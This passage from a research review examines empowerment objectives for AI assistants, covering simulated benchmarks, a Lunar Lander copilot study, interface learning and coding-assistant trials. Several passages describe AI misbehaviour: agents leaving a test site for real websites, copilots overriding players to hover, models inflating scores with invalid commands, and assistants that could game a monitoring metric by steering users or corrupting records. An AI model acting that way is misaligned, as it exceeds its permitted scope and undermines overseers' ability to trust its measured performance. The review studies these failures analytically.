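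The method resembles that of Myers and colleagues, but it works on text. A language encoder first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", receive similar lists. Simple counting would treat them as different states. In a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true empowerment values are known, their rank correlation with the method's estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94.

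The estimates also tracked performance in many cases. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, estimated empowerment in the grid game fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and reward fell too. They also compared four older models in WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four types of site. The relationship was flat on the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Pooling the WebArena results gave a correlation of only 0.39, although measures that counted the variety of states or actions did worse.

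Two of the failures closely resemble what the derivations predict:

- On the imitation Reddit site, a model called Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly but had about as much estimated empowerment as two more successful models. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test site for real websites, including the actual Reddit. It reached many different pages, but they were irrelevant to the task.
- In a test of customer service for a shop, three sizes of Qwen2.5 solved only 3% to 7% of the tasks. The smaller models scored higher for empowerment because they invented many invalid commands, each of which could produce a different error message. In a similar test for an airline, where the models solved 28% to 34% of the tasks, the larger models scored higher, as expected.

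The error messages are like the toggle board because different actions produce distinguishable results that don't help with the task. Song and colleagues could recognise the inflated scores because they had measured task success separately. The models produced these scores by accident, but training a system to maximise the estimate would reward it for producing them.

The estimate may still be useful for monitoring. In a modified shopping site, agents had to find a username and password before they could use the administration pages. Entering valid details scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the estimates contain noticeable errors, but the difference could help flag an agent that is gaining new powers. It would not show whether a person was gaining or losing control over that agent.

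### What the simulated worlds left out

Task success could have revealed most of the predicted failures. The main gap is in the training environments, none of which made an assistant choose between useful help and a larger number of useless options. The assistants could not swap the person's controls or magnify small movements, and they never broke down. The simulated people did not come to rely on the assistant over time, as real people might.

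A small change to Du and colleagues' experiment would add the choice it lacked. Suppose four blocks surround a person at the centre of a five-by-five grid, and the assistant can either move a block or connect a panel of five switches beside the person, but not both. If it moves a block, the person can reach at most 21 cells, or 4.39 bits. If it connects the panel, the person can produce any of 32 settings within five steps, or 5 bits. An assistant that maximised capacity over at least five steps would connect the panel and leave the person trapped, so the success rate would fall from 100% to zero.

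The same experiment would fairly test effective empowerment only if the simulated person sometimes pressed the switches. Running it once with a person who sometimes presses them and once with a person who never does would show how much the protection depends on the person's habits.

To test for dependence, researchers could switch off a trained assistant halfway through an episode and compare how much the person can still achieve with how much someone who had worked alone from the start can achieve. In Overcooked, for example, an assistant might have arranged the kitchen so that the person could no longer reach the onions without it. The average reward with a working assistant would not reveal this.

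Researchers could also run these tests on the proposed repairs, trying Heitzig and Potham's measure with several goal families. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves large-scale estimation and experiments to a companion paper.

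## Trials with people, and what records of real use could show

Unlike simulated people, who follow a fixed program, real people adapt to an assistant and can tell researchers what they think of it. At least three studies have used real people to test assistants trained on empowerment or a related measure. Each had only 12 to 20 participants, who played a video game, moved a cursor, or did short programming exercises.

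### A copilot for a lunar lander

In 2020, Du and colleagues asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft with a main engine and two side thrusters and tries to land between two flags. A copilot program received each command before the spacecraft did. It had access to the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not to the flags' location. It replaced the player's command only if it estimated that another was better by more than a set margin.

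Both copilots earned a reward for landing at the flags. One also earned a bonus of 0.001 times the variance proxy, which is the spread of final positions in simulated runs with random commands. Each participant played 25 practice games and then 50 games with each copilot, which kept learning during play. The order varied, and nobody told participants how the copilots differed.

Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). In earlier tests with simulated pilots, the benefit depended on the kind of mistake the pilot made. For a pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time, the bonus raised the landing rate from 8.5% to 30.7%. For one that tended to repeat its last command, the rate went from 38.4% without the bonus to 37.3% with it.

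Participants also rated both copilots on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). With seven questions, one may show a difference by luck, so Du and colleagues multiplied each p-value by seven. These are four of the results:

| Statement | With bonus | Without bonus | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |
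| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |
| The copilot improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.21 |

Only the third difference remained significant. The first question most directly tests whether the objective increases control, as it is supposed to, and its result is inconclusive. The average favoured the bonus, but the corrected p-value is well above the usual limit of 0.05. Participants' comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters.

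### Why the copilot hovered

When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover instead of landing. A craft in stable flight can still go in many directions, so random commands spread its final positions widely. This keeps the bonus high even if the craft never uses any of the landing sites within reach. A landed craft can barely move, and landing also ends the game and therefore the bonus.

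A made-up example shows how the weight matters. Suppose landing is worth 100 points more than running out of time, and a game lasts at most 1,000 steps. A copilot that lands at step 200 gives up 800 steps of bonus. If it values all steps equally, it will prefer to hover once the bonus exceeds 0.125 points per step. The copilot then rates commands to descend much lower than commands to stay up, so they fall outside the margin and it replaces them.

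Overriding the player does not reduce the bonus, because the simulated runs measure where the craft could go, whoever is steering. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the player and the copilot share control of the craft, so the measure covers both together. A copilot that ignored every command could earn the full bonus while the player had no influence. A measure of the player's own influence would have to include the copilot's overrides in the simulated runs.

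The successful result also relied on knowledge of the task. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and kept 0.001, which performed best. They could do this because they knew that players wanted to land. The trial is good evidence that a small bonus for keeping options open can help a copilot already trained to land, but it did not test an assistant guided only by the bonus.

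### Learning what commands mean

Some people cannot use ordinary controls and have to communicate through eye movements, muscle signals or gestures. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, tried to train an interface for such people without telling it what their commands meant or what they wanted to do. They began with the influence of a command x on the next state s′, given the present state s:

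I(x; s′ | s)

This score cannot identify a good keyboard layout. If a person uses four keys equally often and each types a different letter, the score is 2 bits. If someone rearranges the letters among the keys, each key still types exactly one letter, so the score is still 2 bits. (This is a one-step case of the general result about relabelled goals.)

To favour intuitive layouts, Reddy and colleagues added a term for how strongly the person's commands depend on the situation:

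I(s; x) = H(x) − H(x | s)

They assume that an unintuitive interface makes people's commands noisier, because people are confused, press keys at random under time pressure, or try different commands to see what happens. Noise increases H(x | s), the uncertainty about the command when the situation is known, and so lowers the new term. They keep H(x) in the term because an interface could otherwise score well by frustrating people until they always gave the same command.

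The two terms add up to

I(x; s, s′) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

H(x | s) cancels out of the total because it lowers the new term and raises the original one by the same amount. To see the consequence in the keyboard example, suppose the screen displays the next letter to type, all four letters are equally likely, and wrong presses are spread evenly over the other three keys.

| How often the person presses the right key | Added term | Original term | Total |
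|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 70% | 0.64 bits | 1.36 bits | 2 bits |
| 25% (at random) | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The total is the same for a fluent typist and for someone pressing keys at random. Whenever the person's command can be recovered exactly from the result, the total is H(x), the variety of their commands. The extra term therefore doesn't break the tie in the keyboard example, even if the assumption about noise is correct. It can help only if a bad interface also makes people's commands less varied overall or harder to recover from the result.

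### Results with users

Reddy and colleagues nevertheless found that the score was often informative. They first applied it to records of 540,000 time steps from four earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm, or played Lunar Lander. The score predicted task success in four of five sets of records, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In each set, the interface with the highest average score also had the highest average success.

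In one set of Lunar Lander records, the scores at first had a strong negative correlation with the true rewards. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence on the next step but increased it later in the game. Reddy and colleagues made the correlation positive by using the state at the end of the game instead of the next state. They made this change after comparing the scores with the true rewards, which would not be available for an unknown task. They say the method's main limitation is having to choose a suitable horizon.

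They then trained an interface with 12 participants, who used a mouse to steer a cursor to a target. The interface rotated the direction of movement by an unknown angle, so moving the mouse up might send the cursor left. Each participant tried five random angles. In a separate phase, which some participants did first, a program chose up to 30 angles in sequence to find the one with the highest score. Participants made ten attempts at each angle.

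After less than 30 minutes of training, people reached their targets much faster than they did with random angles. The correlation between score and performance was 0.87. But the final angles clustered around two values, no rotation and a 180-degree rotation, which reverses every direction. The method had largely eliminated the awkward angles in between without reliably choosing the normal controls over the reversed ones.

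Reversed controls did little harm here because participants could adapt. One said they coped with a 180-degree rotation by doing the opposite of the usual movement, and found a 90-degree rotation the hardest. Someone steering a wheelchair near a staircase would have less chance to learn by trial and error.

The formula alone does not explain why the score favoured easy angles, since different commands still move in different directions under every rotation. One possible reason is that people using awkward angles sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where several commands have the same result. Another is that the small neural network estimating the score was trained only briefly, and may have learned simple relationships between command and movement more easily than complicated ones.

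Participants agreed more strongly that the trained system had improved over time (5.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.33 for random angles, p < 0.01). Their sense of control averaged 4.92 with the trained system and 4.08 with random angles. This difference was not significant, but with only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

In a harder test, Reddy played Lunar Lander with hand gestures that a webcam tracked. After 200 games, the interface had learned a comfortable set of gestures that usually prevented crashes and occasionally allowed a landing. This was a demonstration with a single expert, and the interface had only eight adjustable numbers.

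### Writing the predictable code

In 2025, Ellis and colleagues tested their coding assistant, which writes the predictable code and leaves the rest to the programmer. They had trained it to write the longest continuation for which

−log₂ p(continuation | code so far) < η

Here p is a language model's estimate of the continuation's probability, and η is a threshold. The training programs were a language model's attempts at 4,138 competition problems, used in place of code written by human programmers.

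The left-hand side is a rough estimate of entropy, which limits how much influence the programmer could exert by typing the text. The estimate is rough because it uses only the text in the program, not everything the programmer might have written. Suppose a programmer chooses one option 90% of the time and another 10%. The true entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits if the program contains the common option and 3.32 bits if it contains the rare one.

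The probability threshold was much lower in the trial with people than in the simulations. In the simulations, η was 0.32, so a continuation needed a probability above 80%. In the trial, η was 4, because people in a pilot study had tended to prefer that version, and a continuation needed a probability of only 6.25%. A 20-token continuation meets this standard if its tokens (the words or fragments of words that a language model processes) have a typical probability of 87%. But a single token with a probability of 7% also meets it, even though such a token is hard to predict.

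Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python exercises, simulating either a player who walks across a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They first worked alone for up to 25 minutes, then spent up to 15 minutes on the same exercise with each of two assistants. One was the trained assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

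| Result | Trained for empowerment | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

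The preference corresponds to 14 of the 18 participants. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give 0.031, so the preference is significant either way. The difference in relevance was not significant (p = 0.24).

The acceptance rate was 31% higher for the trained assistant, but it made far fewer suggestions, so participants accepted about 17 each, compared with about 21 from the untrained assistant. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with the trained assistant, but its suggestions were only about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from the trained assistant and 16% from the untrained one.

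These results suggest that people like an assistant that interrupts less and writes less at a time. They don't show whether choosing the stopping point by predictability caused this preference. A useful comparison would have been to limit the untrained assistant's suggestions to about ten tokens, roughly the length of the trained one's.

Ellis and colleagues don't report how many participants solved the exercise with each assistant or how quickly, and acceptance rates are a poor substitute for those figures. In one of their simulations, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and solved 16% of the problems. With the trained assistant, the programmer accepted only 32% of suggestions but solved 28% of the problems.

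Ellis and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They reported the same 18-person study and added no new trial. All their experiments used competition-style problems, and they leave more general programming to later work.

### Important decisions and arbitrary ones

Stopping where a language model is uncertain works well only if the model tends to be uncertain about decisions that matter, rather than arbitrary choices such as a variable's name.

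*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested a closely related idea with 30 programmers, who had to correct mistakes in code supplied by an AI system. In one condition, the editor highlighted the tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probabilities. In another, it highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to change, based on how nine other people had corrected the same code. A third condition had no highlighting.

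Highlighting unlikely tokens gave no benefit over no highlighting, while highlighting likely edits helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes. In one example, the model was uncertain about the name of a function, which could have been almost anything, but the mistake was a 1 that should have been −1. The predictions of likely edits had an unusual advantage because they came from people who had already worked on the same code. The study concerned finding mistakes, not deciding when to hand over to the programmer, but it shows that a model's uncertainty can direct people's attention to the wrong place.

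*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined language models' reasoning and compared tokens that help plan a solution with tokens about which the model was highly uncertain. Most planning tokens were among the uncertain ones, but fewer than 10% of the uncertain tokens were for planning. This suggests that an assistant that stopped at every highly uncertain token would stop at most planning decisions, but also at many places where only the wording was undecided.

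Some evidence points the other way. *EARL* (2025) examined code that describes computer hardware and found that uncertainty was highest at tokens that control timing, conditions and the flow of data, which are real design decisions. However, its comparison of individual tokens included only those that occurred at least ten times, which would leave out names that a programmer invents for one program. Hardware code may also leave less room for arbitrary variation than ordinary software.

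A better test is whether the possible continuations lead to programs that behave differently. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about tokens overstates uncertainty about a program, because it includes trivial differences in wording. The alternative is to generate several programs, group those that do the same thing, and calculate entropy over the groups.

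Suppose four names for a variable are equally likely. The entropy is 2 bits over names but zero over behaviour, since the program works the same way with any of them. Suppose also that the model gives a 90% probability to "less than" and 10% to "less than or equal to". The entropy is then 0.47 bits over both text and behaviour, because the choice determines whether a customer who spends exactly £50 gets free delivery. With an 80% threshold, the assistant would leave the variable name to the programmer and write the comparison itself. Measuring entropy over behaviour would rank the comparison above the name, but the assistant would stop at the comparison only if its entropy threshold were below 0.47 bits. It would also need to run unfinished code, or complete it in several ways, before each suggestion.

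Even this would not separate important differences from trivial ones. Two versions of a program behave differently whether they print a message in different colours or charge a customer different amounts.

### Records of deployed systems

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published observations of a deployed assistant trained to maximise people's empowerment. The evidence about real use comes from assistants trained in other ways.

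*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that people gave interactions higher approval ratings when the interactions had more potential to disempower them. Training an assistant to maximise short-term satisfaction could therefore reduce people's control in the long run. This is also a reason for caution about the coding trial, whose clearest result was that participants preferred one assistant after using it for 15 minutes. The study recommends interviews with users, records that follow the same person over several sessions, and randomised trials.

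Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a "satisfaction floor" that can be calculated in bits from ordinary records. It is a lower bound on goal revelation, the information that events carry about which goal a person was pursuing. Unlike the earlier bound based on individual power, it allows goals to overlap and does not require estimating what would have happened if people had wanted something else.

The calculation uses three numbers:

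- N is the number of goals in the goal family.
- P is the share of episodes in which people achieved the goal they were pursuing.
- K is the average number of goals met per episode, whether or not the person was pursuing them.

If someone paired each episode with a goal picked at random, the episode would meet that goal with a probability of K/N. The theorem compares this chance rate, q = K/N, with the actual success rate:

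goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side is the relative entropy between two coin flips, one that lands heads with probability P and one with probability q. Goal revelation is also a relative entropy, between the real pairings of goals with events and random pairings. The proof keeps only whether the events in each pairing met the goal. Discarding the other details cannot increase relative entropy, so the right-hand side is a lower limit on goal revelation.

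For example, suppose there are 10 possible goals, people succeed 80% of the time, and an average episode meets 1.5 goals. The chance rate is 15%, and the floor is

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.15) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.85) ≈ 1.51 bits

The most that anyone could learn about the goal is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The table shows how the floor changes.

| Success rate | Goals met per episode | Chance rate | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
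| 100% | 1 | 10% | 3.32 bits |
| 80% | 1.5 | 15% | 1.51 bits |
| 80% | 5 | 50% | 0.28 bits |
| 80% | 8 | 80% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1 | 10% | 0.15 bits |

In the fourth row, people usually get what they want, but they would do just as well if the system ignored them. In the last row, the system always delivers something other than what the person wants, so the outcome still reveals a little about the goal. Anyone using the floor therefore has to check that the success rate is above the chance rate.

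The floor would be zero for the hovering copilot, however large the variance bonus, because if the craft never lands, the success rate and the number of goals met are both zero. Suppose the trial had ten possible landing sites and nobody landed at the wrong one. The floor would then be 0.74 bits for the copilot with the bonus, which had a 33% success rate, and 0.36 bits for the copilot without it, which had a 17% success rate.

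### What the records would need to contain

For each episode, the records must identify the goal the person was pursuing and every goal on the list that the episode met. Software can often check which goals were met, for example by running tests on a finished program. Identifying the person's goal is harder, because most records contain requests and clicks, not goals. An assistant's own guess is a poor substitute, because if it misunderstands a request and then carries out what it thought the person meant, the record will show a success.

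The theorem also assumes that all the goals are equally likely. Real users want some things much more often than others, so an analyst would have to reweight the episodes so that each goal counts equally. The estimates for rare goals would then rest on few episodes. Even with 100 equally weighted episodes and a measured success rate of 80%, the true rate could plausibly lie between 72% and 88%. With a chance rate of 15%, the floor would be between 1.2 and 1.9 bits.

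Records from outages could show whether people depend on the assistant. If the success rate fell from 80% to 30% when the assistant was unavailable, and the chance rate stayed at 15%, the floor would fall from 1.51 bits to 0.10. Comparing the outage figures with those of people who had never used the assistant would show whether it had weakened its users' ability to manage alone. These measurements would still miss any goals that weren't on the list.

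Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the floor as "a monitor rather than a training signal", because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. An assistant rewarded this way could raise its score by steering people towards easy goals, or by influencing how the records label people's goals.

The assistant could also score higher by preventing good things that people had not asked for. In the example with 10 goals, people achieve the goal they are pursuing in 80% of episodes and meet an average of 0.7 other goals incidentally, for a total of 1.5 per episode. If the assistant blocked enough incidental successes to reduce that total to 1, the chance rate would fall to 10% and the floor would rise from 1.51 bits to 1.97. People would achieve the goals they were pursuing as often as before, but would lose an average of half an incidental goal per episode.
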